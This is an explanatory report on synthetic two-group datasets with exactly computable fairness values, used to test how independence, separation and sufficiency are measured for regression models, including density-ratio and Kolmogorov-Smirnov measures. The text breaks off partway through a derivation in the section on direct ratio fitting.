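# Synthetic two-group data with known fairness values as a test of fairness measurement methods

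## What does a fairness measure report, and why is the true value usually unknown?

Synthetic two-group data with known fairness values are artificial datasets for testing methods that measure how fairly a predictive model treats two groups of people. On real data, these methods sometimes produce conflicting results. The true value is unknown because it depends on the full distributions behind the data, and a real dataset is only a sample from them. A researcher who chooses the distributions and draws both groups from them can calculate the true value and see which methods come close to it.

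Group fairness, the subject of this report, compares a model's treatment of whole groups, whereas individual fairness is about whether similar people get similar predictions. For example, an insurer might predict each customer's medical costs for the coming year from age, body mass index, smoking and other factors, and set premiums accordingly. Predicting a number is regression, while sorting customers into categories, such as high-cost and not high-cost, is classification. A regulator might want to know whether the insurer's model treats men and women alike, which can mean at least three things.

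### Three criteria

According to Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan's *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020), most group fairness measures are special cases of three criteria, which the paper takes from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and machine learning*. Here Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true outcome and A is the group, with A=1 for the privileged group and A=0 for the unprivileged one. By convention, the privileged group is the one with a historical advantage, though the arithmetic requires only two labels; here men will be A=1. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "given".

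- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ A: the prediction is unrelated to group. Men and women get the same spread of predicted costs. Much of the literature calls this demographic parity or statistical parity.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y: the prediction is unrelated to group given the true outcome. Among customers whose care really costs $10,000, men and women get the same spread of predictions.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ: the true outcome is unrelated to group given the prediction. Among customers with a prediction of $10,000, the real costs of men and women have the same spread.

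A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 US communities, is a standard test case. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, split the communities into two groups by the Black share of the population and found a mean violent crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other. A model that predicted every community's rate perfectly would satisfy separation and sufficiency, because there would be no errors for group membership to explain, but it would fail independence by a wide margin. Which failure matters is an ethical and legal question. Measurement methods only estimate how far a model departs from the chosen criterion.

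### Why counting works for yes-or-no predictions

Suppose the insurer's model only decides whether to flag each customer as high-cost. A small table of invented figures for 500 men and 500 women can show all three criteria as shares.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all customers (independence) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Flagged, among the truly high-cost (separation) | 96 of 120 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
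| Flagged, among the rest (separation) | 54 of 380 (14%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |
| Truly high-cost, among the flagged (sufficiency) | 96 of 150 (64%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Truly high-cost, among the unflagged (sufficiency) | 24 of 350 (6.9%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |

The usual measure of independence is the difference between the two shares in the top row, here ten percentage points. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, define it as the unprivileged group's share of positive predictions minus the privileged group's. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, quote a similar rule from US employment guidelines. Under that rule, if employers select 50 per cent of applicants from the most successful group, they must select at least 40 per cent, four-fifths of that rate, from every other racial, ethnic or sex group.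 A different thousand customers would give slightly different shares, but two auditors who apply the same formula to the same table get the same number, and its meaning is clear.

When the model predicts costs in dollars, almost no two customers share a prediction. At most one man and one woman might have a prediction of exactly $8,412.17, so an auditor learns nothing by comparing the groups' shares at single values. The auditor instead compares density curves, whose height at a given value shows how concentrated a group's predictions are around it. Independence requires the men's and women's curves to be identical. Steinberg and colleagues point out that someone who has only data must either assume a formula for the curves or estimate them numerically. Separation is harder to measure because it requires a separate pair of curves for every possible true cost, and the data contain only one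 customer for most true costs. Sufficiency has the same difficulty with predicted costs.

One shortcut is to compare averages, as Suárez Ferreira and colleagues do in their own experiments by subtracting the privileged group's mean prediction from the unprivileged group's. This can miss differences in spread. Suppose predictions for both sexes follow normal curves centred on $10,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000 for men and $5,000 for women. The difference in means is zero, yet about 16 per cent of women and almost no men get a prediction above $15,000 and a correspondingly high premium. Steinberg and colleagues warn about this case, in which groups have equal averages but unequal variances. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) therefore distinguishes strong demographic parity, which requires predictions to be fully independent of group, from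 weak demographic parity.

Counting is still unreliable if the auditor turns the dollar predictions back into yes or no, because the result depends on the cut-off. In the previous example, half of each sex is above a cut-off of $10,000, so there is no gap, but raising the cut-off to $15,000 produces a gap of 16 percentage points. Under Agarwal and colleagues' definition, independence holds only if, for every value of z, the share of predictions at or above z is the same in every group.

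### Four ways to measure independence in regression

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the comparison of two whole distributions to one number. A 2024 study compared the four below. The example of the men and women with equal means and unequal spreads can illustrate each one.

Agarwal and colleagues discretise the prediction scale into a grid of evenly spaced values and treat each value as a cut-off, which turns one regression problem into many yes-or-no problems. The measure is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between a group's share of predictions at or above it and the whole population's share. A finer grid comes closer to the exact condition. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the approximation error and extra tuning to be the method's main drawback.

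The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance** is the largest gap, across all values t, between the share of men and the share of women with predictions at or below t. Chzhen and colleagues compute it from the test data by counting, with no grid or density estimate. In the example, the gap is largest near $11,800, where 96 per cent of men and 64 per cent of women have predictions at or below that amount, so the distance is about 0.32.

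**Rényi maximal correlation** is the highest ordinary correlation between prediction and group that can be reached by transforming each with any function. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed it for fairness because it runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when prediction and group are independent. In the example, the ordinary correlation between predicted cost and sex is zero, but the squared distance from $10,000 correlates with sex, so the measure would be above 0. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) explains that the coefficient is hard to compute in practice because nobody can search through all functions, so users approximate it.

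The **density ratio** is the height of the men's curve divided by the height of the women's curve at the same value. The measure averages this ratio over all data points. Steinberg and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier that infers a customer's group from the prediction, and they treat a ratio of 1 at every value as perfect fairness. In the example, the ratio is 5 at $10,000 and about 0.00003 at $15,000.

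On the first three measures, 0 means fair and the maximum is 1, while on the density ratio, 1 means fair and there is no upper limit. A distance of 0.3 and a ratio of 2.3 therefore can't be compared directly, so the methods have to be compared by whether they rank the same models in the same order.

### The 2024 comparison

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) tested whether fairness measurement methods agree with one another in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*. They trained 22 models, ranging from random forests and support-vector machines to neural networks, on each of three public datasets. The models predicted students' grade averages in the Law School data (20,649 records) and violent crime in the Communities and Crime data, with race as the protected attribute in both. In the Insurance data, they predicted medical charges, with gender as the protected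 attribute. The researchers then used every method to score all 22 models on each dataset and correlated the scores of each pair of methods.

They used two correlation coefficients. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces each score by its rank and measures how well the rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. For example, if one method gives five models the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and a second gives them 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.5, the first ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The squared differences in rank add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. With n items and no ties, Spearman correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1), which here is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Pearson correlation for the same scores is 0.95. If the second method had scored the last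 model at 40 instead of 2.5, Pearson would drop to 0.81, but Spearman would stay at 0.9 because the model's rank would not change.

The Spearman correlations between the four methods were as follows.

| Pair of methods | Law School | Communities and Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretising and Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Discretising and Rényi | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Rényi | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
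| Density ratio and discretising | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Density ratio and Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Density ratio and Rényi | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The first two methods had Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.90 or above on every dataset, but this agreement is weak evidence that either measures fairness well. With only two groups, the gap between one group and the whole population equals the gap between the two groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population, and that share is fixed within a dataset. So discretising, with the gap as Agarwal and colleagues define it, should give nearly the same ranking as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance whether or not either is a good guide to fairness.

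The density ratio differs most from the other three measures, though on the Law School data it ranked the models much as they did. On the Insurance data its correlation with the other three averaged about 0.36, and its correlation with the Rényi method was too weak to distinguish from chance with 22 models. On the Communities and Crime data, its Spearman correlation with discretising was 0.83 but its Pearson correlation was only 0.54. A few very large scores would produce that pattern, as the score of 40 did in the five-model example, and only the density ratio can produce such scores.

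The results for separation were no better. Almajed and colleagues measured it with two methods, one based on density ratios and one on Rényi correlation. The Spearman correlation between the two methods' results was 0.86 on the Law School data, 0.64 on Communities and Crime, and -0.17 on Insurance, where the Pearson correlation was -0.31. Neither negative value differs significantly from zero, so the Insurance results show no clear relationship between the two methods. Even on the other two datasets, plots of the individual models showed ranges where unfairness rose according to one method and fell according to the other. An engineer comparing two versions of a model could conclude that a fix had reduced unfairness or increased it, depending on the method.

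### What disagreement leaves open

The Insurance result has more than one possible explanation. The dataset has only 1,338 records, about a fifteenth as many as the Law School data. Also, if the 22 models treated men and women about equally well, their true scores would lie close together and each method would mostly be ranking sampling noise. But small differences between groups cannot alone explain the result, because the four methods agreed best on the Law School data, where the differences were also small. When Chzhen and colleagues trained ordinary models on those data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances were only 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 on Communities and Crime.

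Two methods can also give conflicting results when both are correct. For example, one model might place 50 per cent of men in a low cost band, 49 per cent in a middle band and 1 per cent in a high band, and place 50, 49.99 and 0.01 per cent of women in the same bands. A second model might use only two bands and place 40 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women in the lower one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.01 for the first model and 0.20 for the second, so the second looks far worse. With equal numbers of men and women, the averaged density ratio is 1.49 for the first model and 1.08 for the second. The first now looks worse because men are a hundred times more likely than women to be placed in its high band. All four figures are exact, but the two measures give different weight to differences in the sparse end of the distribution, so each has its own true value.

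The measures may also disagree because one of the estimates is bad. The Rényi and density-ratio figures both come from approximations that can be inaccurate, and a correlation between two methods cannot show which one is wrong. Almajed and colleagues recommend that researchers use several measures side by side. This is a sensible way to detect a problem, but it gives researchers no way to choose between the measures when they conflict. Going with the majority would be misleading, because two of the four methods are nearly the same.

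Settling the matter requires data whose true fairness value can be known independently of every method under test. For that, the tester needs the two density curves from which the groups were drawn. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) therefore drew their groups from curves they had chosen in advance. The Insurance records are also artificial, simulated from US Census Bureau statistics according to RDocumentation's *insurance* page, but someone with only the finished records can't know the true value any more than they could with real customers.

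## How are the two groups generated, and what are their exact fairness values?

Almajed and colleagues drew the two groups from two normal (bell-shaped) curves and changed only the distance between the curves. Each data point is a random number, which stands in for a model's prediction, and a label that assigns it to a group. The data involve no regression model or customers, so "privileged" and "unprivileged" are only names for the two curves.

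In the steps below, N(a, 1) means a normal curve with mean a and standard deviation 1.

1. Draw 500 values from N(0, 1) and label them A=0, the unprivileged group.
2. Draw 500 values from N(m, 1) and label them A=1, the privileged group. The number m is the mean shift, the distance between the two group means in standard deviations.
3. Put the 1,000 values together as Feature 1 of a single dataset.
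4. For each of the 1,000 points, draw a second number from N(0, 1), whichever group the point belongs to. This is Feature 2. Separation requires a true outcome as well as a prediction, and Feature 2 supplies it.
5. Start with m = 0 and repeat with m = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 3.9, which makes 40 datasets.

For the insurer, suppose women's predicted costs average $10,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000, and men's have the same standard deviation. A mean shift of 1 puts the men's average at $12,000, and a mean shift of 3.9 puts it at $17,800. Measuring in standard deviations instead of dollars loses no generality, because a change of units stretches both curves equally. *Regularized Variational and Spectral Log-Density-Ratio Estimation in the Gaussian Location Model* (Bach, 2026) makes the same simplification for normal distributions in any number of dimensions. The 40 datasets can therefore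 represent any two normal curves of equal spread whose means are up to 3.9 standard deviations apart.

There is only one dataset for each mean shift, so chance affects every comparison between neighbouring datasets. The difference between two averages of 500 values has a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is not much smaller than the 0.1 step between shifts. If the researchers drew new points for every dataset, the gap between the sample averages would be larger in the "fairer" of two neighbouring datasets about 13 per cent of the time. The paper does not specify whether they did this or reused the same 500 unprivileged points.

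### The density ratio and its average

The height of the unprivileged curve at a value x is exp(−x²/2) times a constant. The height of the privileged curve is exp(−(x − m)²/2) times the same constant. Dividing the second by the first cancels the constant and leaves the density ratio:

r(x) = exp(x²/2 − (x − m)²/2) = exp(mx − m²/2)

The ratio equals 1 at the midpoint between the two means, where the curves cross, and each unit increase in x multiplies it by exp(m). At m = 2, for example, the ratio is 0.14 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1, 7.4 at x = 2 and 403 at x = 4.

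The mean-ratio measure averages r(x) over everyone, and the easiest way to calculate it is to take the groups separately. Write p₀ for the unprivileged curve and p₁ for the privileged one. Averaging over the unprivileged group weights each ratio by p₀, which cancels the p₀ in the denominator:

∫ (p₁(x) / p₀(x)) p₀(x) dx = ∫ p₁(x) dx = 1

The answer is 1 for every m, and for any other pair of curves where the unprivileged curve is above zero wherever the privileged one is. The unprivileged half of the data therefore contributes the same amount to the score, on average, in the fairest dataset as in the least fair.

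All the variation comes from the privileged half. A privileged value can be written as m + Z, where Z comes from N(0, 1). Substituting this into the formula gives r = exp(m²/2) × exp(mZ). The average of exp(mZ) is exp(m²/2), a standard property of the normal curve that Bach also uses, so the average ratio over the privileged group is exp(m²/2) × exp(m²/2) = exp(m²). With equal groups, the population value, meaning the value computed from the distributions with no sampling, is

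(1 + exp(m²)) / 2

This can never be less than 1. The ratio r has mean 1 over the unprivileged group, so its variance there (the chi-square divergence) is the average of r² minus 1. That average of r² is ∫ p₁²/p₀ dx, which is also the average of r over the privileged group. The privileged average is therefore 1 plus the variance, and it equals 1 only if the ratio is the same everywhere, which means that the two curves are identical. So with exact densities, the measure behaves as a test of independence should, reaching its minimum of 1 only when the model is fair.

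If the privileged group makes up a share π of the data, the formula becomes

(1 − π) + π exp(m²)

The same two curves can then produce very different scores. At m = 2 the value is 6.4 if a tenth of the data are privileged, 27.8 if half are, and 49.2 if nine-tenths are. An insurer with mostly male customers would look several times less fair than one with mostly female customers, even if both used the same model and the curves for each sex were the same. If the groups are unequal in size, swapping which one is called privileged can also change the score, from 49.2 to 6.4 in a dataset with a 90:10 split. This problem disappears with 500 points in each group, because the curves are mirror images of each other. It can matter in other data, such as the simulations in which Steinberg and colleagues gave each point a 70 per cent chance of belonging to group A=1.

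### Exact values of the other measures

The other common measures also have exact values for two normal curves. Most need only Φ(z), the share of a standard normal curve below z, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

Overlap is the area that lies under both curves. The privileged curve is lower to the left of the crossing point at m/2, and the area under it there is Φ(−m/2). The unprivileged curve is lower to the right, where the area is the same by symmetry, so the overlap is 2Φ(−m/2). With groups of equal size, the best way to guess a point's group is to check which side of m/2 it lies on, and the error rate is half the overlap. At m = 3.9 that is 2.6 per cent, or about 26 points in a dataset of 1,000.

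The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two groups' shares at or below the same value. This gap grows while the unprivileged curve is higher and shrinks afterwards, so it is largest where the curves cross, at m/2. The distance is therefore Φ(m/2) − Φ(−m/2) = 2Φ(m/2) − 1, which equals 1 minus the overlap. If the groups are the same size and the grid is fine enough, the discretising measure of Agarwal and colleagues is half this distance, Φ(m/2) − ½.

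If the insurer adds a surcharge for everyone whose prediction is above a cut-off t, the measure of interest is the selection-rate gap, the difference between the two groups' shares above t. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, subtract the unprivileged group's share from the privileged group's, the reverse of Suárez Ferreira and colleagues' order. For two normal curves the gap is Φ(t) − Φ(t − m). It equals the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance at t = m/2 and is smaller at any other cut-off. A fixed cut-off also limits how large the gap can be. At t = 1, about 16 per cent of the unprivileged group are above the cut-off whatever the mean shift, so the gap can't exceed 0.84. Zeng and colleagues also tested their algorithm for yes-or-no predictions against a known answer, using synthetic data for which they could derive the most accurate fair classifier.

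The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one group's points would have to move for its curve to match the other group's. It equals m here, because moving every unprivileged point up by m makes the curves match, and no smaller average movement could close the gap of m between the means. Unlike the other measures here, the Wasserstein distance is in the units of the prediction. For the insurer with a standard deviation of $2,000, a mean shift of one standard deviation is a Wasserstein distance of $2,000.

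The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the privileged group. The logarithm is mx − m²/2 and the average privileged value is m, so the divergence is m² − m²/2 = m²/2, which agrees with Bach's general formula. Exchanging the groups gives the same value. Without the logarithm, the average would grow much faster, as the exponential of m².

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the group. Steinberg and colleagues divide it by the entropy of the group label, which is the uncertainty before anyone sees the prediction, to obtain a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (the prediction reveals the group completely). Let q(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), which is the exact probability that a point at x belongs to the privileged group when the groups are equal. The uncertainty that remains at x, in bits, is

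h(x) = −q(x) log₂ q(x) − (1 − q(x)) log₂ (1 − q(x))

and the normalised mutual information is 1 minus the average of h(x) over both groups. At m = 2, a point at x = 1 could equally well come from either group, so the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. At x = 3 the ratio is 54.6, the probability is 0.98 and the remaining uncertainty is only 0.13 bits.

No simple formula exists for the average of h(x). *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) attributes this to the logarithm of a sum of densities, which appears whenever two curves are mixed. But the integral has only one variable, so a computer can evaluate it to any precision needed. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) proves that for two such normal curves, mixed in any proportion, mutual information is zero at m = 0, rises with every increase in m and approaches the entropy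 of the label. The normalised version therefore approaches 1.

Rényi maximal correlation also requires numerical integration, but it doesn't require the search through all possible functions that makes it hard to estimate from real data. When there are two groups and their curves are known, q(x) is the transformation of the prediction that correlates best with the group. The squared coefficient is the variance of q(x) divided by the group label's variance, which is ¼ for groups of equal size.

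The table gives the exact values for equal groups at five mean shifts.

| Measure | Formula | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 3.9 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | (1 + exp(m²))/2 | 1 | 1.86 | 27.8 | 4,052 | 2.02 million | 1 upwards, no limit |
| KL divergence | m²/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 7.61 | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Wasserstein distance | m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 0 upwards, no limit |
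| Overlap | 2Φ(−m/2) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1 down to 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 2Φ(m/2) − 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0 to 1 |
| Selection-rate gap at t = 1 | Φ(1) − Φ(1 − m) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0 to 0.84 for m ≥ 0 |
| Rényi maximal correlation | numerical | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 to 1 |
| Normalised mutual information | numerical | 0 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0 to 1 |

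All eight measures rank the 40 datasets in the same order, from the smallest mean shift to the largest. If two methods rank these datasets differently, at least one is wrong, even if they measure different things. For the two insurance models with a few customers in a high cost band, measuring different things could explain conflicting rankings.

The measures grow at very different rates. Between m = 3 and m = 3.9 the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance rises by 0.08, while the mean ratio becomes about 500 times larger. The mean ratio more than doubles between m = 3.8 and m = 3.9. A regulator who looked at the bounded measures would conclude that both datasets are close to the worst possible case and that the difference between them hardly matters. The mean ratio has no maximum, so its values of 4,052 and 2.02 million don't show how close either dataset is to the worst case. Steinberg and colleagues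 proposed normalised mutual information as an alternative partly because density ratios have this weakness.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov row also gives a rough idea of which mean shifts are realistic. The distances that Chzhen and colleagues measured for ordinary models correspond to mean shifts of about 0.2 to 0.4 on the Law School data and 1.2 to 1.5 on Communities and Crime. These conversions assume normal curves of equal spread, which real predictions may not have. If the conversions are roughly right, the mean shifts in the upper half of the synthetic range are larger than those in either dataset.

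### Separation and sufficiency

Feature 2 makes it possible to run estimators of separation on the synthetic data, but it adds no new true value. Take Feature 1 as the prediction and Feature 2 as the true outcome y. Separation compares the two groups' predictions among points with the same outcome. The outcome comes from the same curve in both groups and has no connection with the prediction, so restricting the comparison to one outcome leaves both prediction curves as they were:

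p(x | A=1, y) / p(x | A=0, y) = p(x | A=1) / p(x | A=0) = exp(mx − m²/2)

The exact separation ratio therefore equals the exact independence ratio at every point and for every m. The same is true of the other measures. For example, normalised mutual information at m = 2 is 0.49 for both separation and independence.

Sufficiency compares the two groups' outcomes among points with the same prediction. Those outcomes come from N(0, 1) in both groups, so the two densities are equal and their ratio is always 1. The data are therefore perfectly fair by this criterion, even at m = 3.9, where a prediction nearly always reveals the group.

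In the corresponding insurance example, men and women would have the same medical costs, and the model's predictions would be unrelated to those costs but higher on average for men. Sufficiency holds because a customer's prediction gives no information about the cost, and knowing the customer's sex as well doesn't help. In Steinberg and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, each prediction was the true outcome plus random noise that depended on the group, so the three criteria could give different results for the same data.

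Almajed and colleagues computed exact values for independence only. They could have used the same 40 values to score the separation estimates, which they compared only with one another. To estimate separation well, an estimator has to detect from the data that Feature 2 is irrelevant, and any difference between its separation and independence scores on the same dataset is estimation error. Exact sufficiency values would have been less useful for their purposes, because Spearman correlation is undefined when all 40 values in one list are the same. They could still have been used to check for false alarms, since any estimate far from 1 would be wrong.

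### Population value and sample value

There are two candidates for the true mean ratio of a synthetic dataset. The population value is (1 + exp(m²))/2 and depends only on m. The sample value is the average of the exact ratios at the points that happened to be drawn:

(1/n) Σ exp(m xᵢ − m²/2)

Computing it requires the formula for the curves, so it is as unavailable for real data as the population value is.

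A dataset of six points shows how the sample value can differ from the population value. Suppose m = 1, the unprivileged points are −1, 0 and 1, and the privileged points are 0, 1 and 2. The six ratios are 0.22, 0.61, 1.65, 0.61, 1.65 and 4.48. The sample value is their average, 1.54, while the population value is 1.86. If the last point were 3 instead of 2, its ratio would be 12.18 and the sample value would be 2.82.

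With 500 points in each group, the sample and population values are much closer, at least for small mean shifts. At m = 1, the sample value varies around 1.86 with a standard deviation of 0.085. Small differences can still change a ranking, however. At m = 0 every ratio is 1, so the sample value is exactly 1. At m = 0.1 the population value is 1.005 and the sample value has a standard deviation of 0.003, so in about 6 per cent of samples the value is below 1 and the dataset ranks as fairer than the one with identical groups. At large mean shifts, the sample value is usually far below the population value, because the values that dominate the population average are too rare to appear among 500 points.

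The population value describes how a model treats men and women in general, which is what a regulator wants to know. A researcher testing whether an estimator has learned the density ratio correctly should use the sample value instead. The method of Steinberg and colleagues averages the estimated ratios over the data points, so even a perfect classifier would produce the sample value, and comparing that result with the population value would count sampling error as a fault in the classifier.

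Almajed and colleagues explain only that they can calculate the "actual" value because they know both density functions, but this would let them calculate either candidate. They also refer to "the actual fairness of the dataset", which fits the sample value slightly better but is too loose to settle the question. The paper gives a GitHub address for its code, where readers could check.

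## How do the tested methods estimate fairness from samples?

An auditor with real data has predictions, true outcomes and group labels, but no formula for the two density curves. Estimating each curve separately and dividing works badly where the unprivileged curve is close to zero, because a small error in the denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. Steinberg and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict each person's group and convert its outputs into density ratios. This method needs no access to the model under audit, so an auditor can also apply it to decisions that people made. Almajed and colleagues tested it with five classifiers, and also tested methods that fit the density ratio directly.

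### From density ratio to odds

The conversion uses Bayes' rule. For a customer with prediction ŷ,

P(A=1 | ŷ) = p(ŷ | A=1) P(A=1) / p(ŷ)

and the same formula holds for A=0. Dividing one by the other removes p(ŷ), and rearranging gives

p(ŷ | A=1) / p(ŷ | A=0) = [P(A=1 | ŷ) / P(A=0 | ŷ)] × [P(A=0) / P(A=1)]

The left side is the density ratio. On the right, the first bracket is the odds that a customer with this prediction is a man, and the second bracket corrects for the numbers of men and women in the data. Suppose 80 per cent of customers with predictions near $14,000 are men, but men are 40 per cent of all customers. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, the correction is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the density ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

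The core classifier supplies the odds. It takes ŷ as input and returns ρ(ŷ), an estimate of the probability that the customer belongs to the privileged group. Write o(ŷ) for the odds ρ(ŷ) / (1 − ρ(ŷ)). If n₁ of the n data points are privileged and n₀ are unprivileged, the estimated mean ratio for independence is

(n₀/n₁) × (1/n) Σ o(ŷᵢ)

The other two criteria require two more classifiers, one that guesses the group from the true outcome y and one that uses both y and ŷ. The estimates are

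- separation: (1/n) Σ o(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / o(yᵢ)
- sufficiency: (1/n) Σ o(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / o(ŷᵢ)

The correction for group size cancels in both the separation and sufficiency formulas. The separation formula measures how much the prediction helps to guess a customer's sex when the true cost is known. The sufficiency formula measures how much the true cost helps to guess the customer's sex when the prediction is known.

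The table shows the calculation for three women and two men, with invented classifier outputs.

| Customer and predicted cost | ρ(ŷ) | ρ(y) | ρ(y, ŷ) | Independence ratio | Separation ratio | Sufficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, $6,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Woman, $8,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Man, $10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
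| Woman, $11,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Man, $14,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | | 1.81 | 1.70 | 1.03 |

For the man at $14,000, the odds from the prediction are 4, and multiplying by n₀/n₁ = 3/2 gives an independence ratio of 6. His odds from the true cost are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and his odds from both inputs are 4, so his separation ratio is also 6. His sufficiency ratio is 4/4 = 1, because the true cost adds no information beyond his prediction. The averages suggest that the model violates independence and separation but nearly satisfies sufficiency. This man accounts for about two-thirds of the independence score.

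### What the core classifier changes

The estimate depends on the classifier's probabilities, so they must be accurate, which takes more than guessing the right group most of the time. Among customers given a 0.8 probability of being men, about 80 per cent should be men. Steinberg and colleagues therefore require training with a proper loss, an error score that is lowest on average when the classifier outputs the true probabilities. Log loss, the usual choice for logistic regression, is one example.

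**Logistic regression** assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a straight line, b₀ + b₁ŷ, and chooses the two coefficients that make the observed group labels most probable. This assumption is correct for two normal curves of equal spread, because the logarithm of their exact density ratio is mx − m²/2. It is wrong for the earlier example, where men's and women's predictions both centre on $10,000 but have standard deviations of $1,000 and $5,000. The log ratio is then a parabola, highest at $10,000. With equal numbers of men and women, the best straight line through it is flat, so logistic regression would estimate a ratio of 1 everywhere and give the model a perfect score, although the exact mean ratio is about 2.3.

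In their own simulation, Steinberg and colleagues passed the inputs through a set of randomly placed bump-shaped functions before fitting a logistic regression, which allows the log odds to curve. Almajed and colleagues call the logistic regression in their version a linear classifier, so it can miss differences in spread that the original could detect.

**Ridge** and **lasso** are logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge penalises the square of b₁ and lasso its absolute value, and both pull the slope towards zero. A strong enough lasso penalty makes the slope exactly zero, so every customer gets the same odds and the model looks perfectly fair. Almajed and colleagues expected the penalties to matter little because these classifiers have only one or two inputs, and on their real datasets the three linear cores ranked models in nearly the same order. The estimated ratios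 are more sensitive to the penalties than the rankings are. At a mean shift of 2, the exact ratio at x = 4 is 403. If a penalty reduces the slope by a tenth without moving the crossing point, the ratio falls to 221.

**Kernel logistic regression** replaces the straight line with a weighted sum of similarities between the new point and each training point. *Binary kernel logistic regression* (Consolo, Manno and Amaldi, 2026) describes it as a widely used classification method. The formula for similarity is called a kernel, and Fontaine's *Kernel Logistic Regression* (2020), the software that the 2025 study cites, offers two.

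- The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), is a bump centred on a training point x′. The sum of many bumps can follow almost any curve, but it levels off beyond the last data point, where the exact log ratio for two normal curves keeps rising.
- With a polynomial kernel of degree d, the log odds are a polynomial of degree d in the prediction. Polynomials are least reliable at the ends of the data. Suppose the mean shift is 2 and the fit wrongly includes an extra term of 0.05(x − 1)³. The estimated ratio is then 5 per cent too high at x = 2 but almost four times too high at x = 4.

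The user must also choose a penalty, a width for the Gaussian kernel and a degree for the polynomial one. The examples in *KLR*, the software's introductory page, use a penalty of 1 with the Gaussian kernel and a penalty of 0.001 with a polynomial of degree 3. The main text of the 2025 study does not give its settings, so a difference between two kernel cores could come from the kernels or from their settings.

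More flexible cores can still help. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (*Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, 2020) trained linear models with a penalty for unfairness, estimating unfairness at each training step with a small core classifier. On the Communities and Crime data, a core with only straight-line terms performed badly, which they attribute to a systematic bias from its limited flexibility. Adding squares and products of the inputs made it one of the most efficient methods in the comparison. On the Law School data, the straight-line core was mostly adequate.

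If the core classifier guesses the group no better than chance, either the model is fair or the classifier is too simple to find the difference, and an auditor can't easily tell which. Steinberg and colleagues note that cross-validation, which tests a classifier on data held back from training, doesn't distinguish the two. They suggest plotting predictions against outcomes and inspecting the plot, which is practical only when there are few dimensions.

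### Fitting the ratio directly

Ratio matching uses no classifier. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, look for a function g(x) that is as close as possible to the density ratio r(x) in squared error. The ratio is unknown, but the error formula doesn't need it. Weighting the squared error by the unprivileged density p₀ gives

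½ ∫ (g − r)² p₀ dx = ½ ∫ g² p₀ dx − ∫ g r p₀ dx + constant

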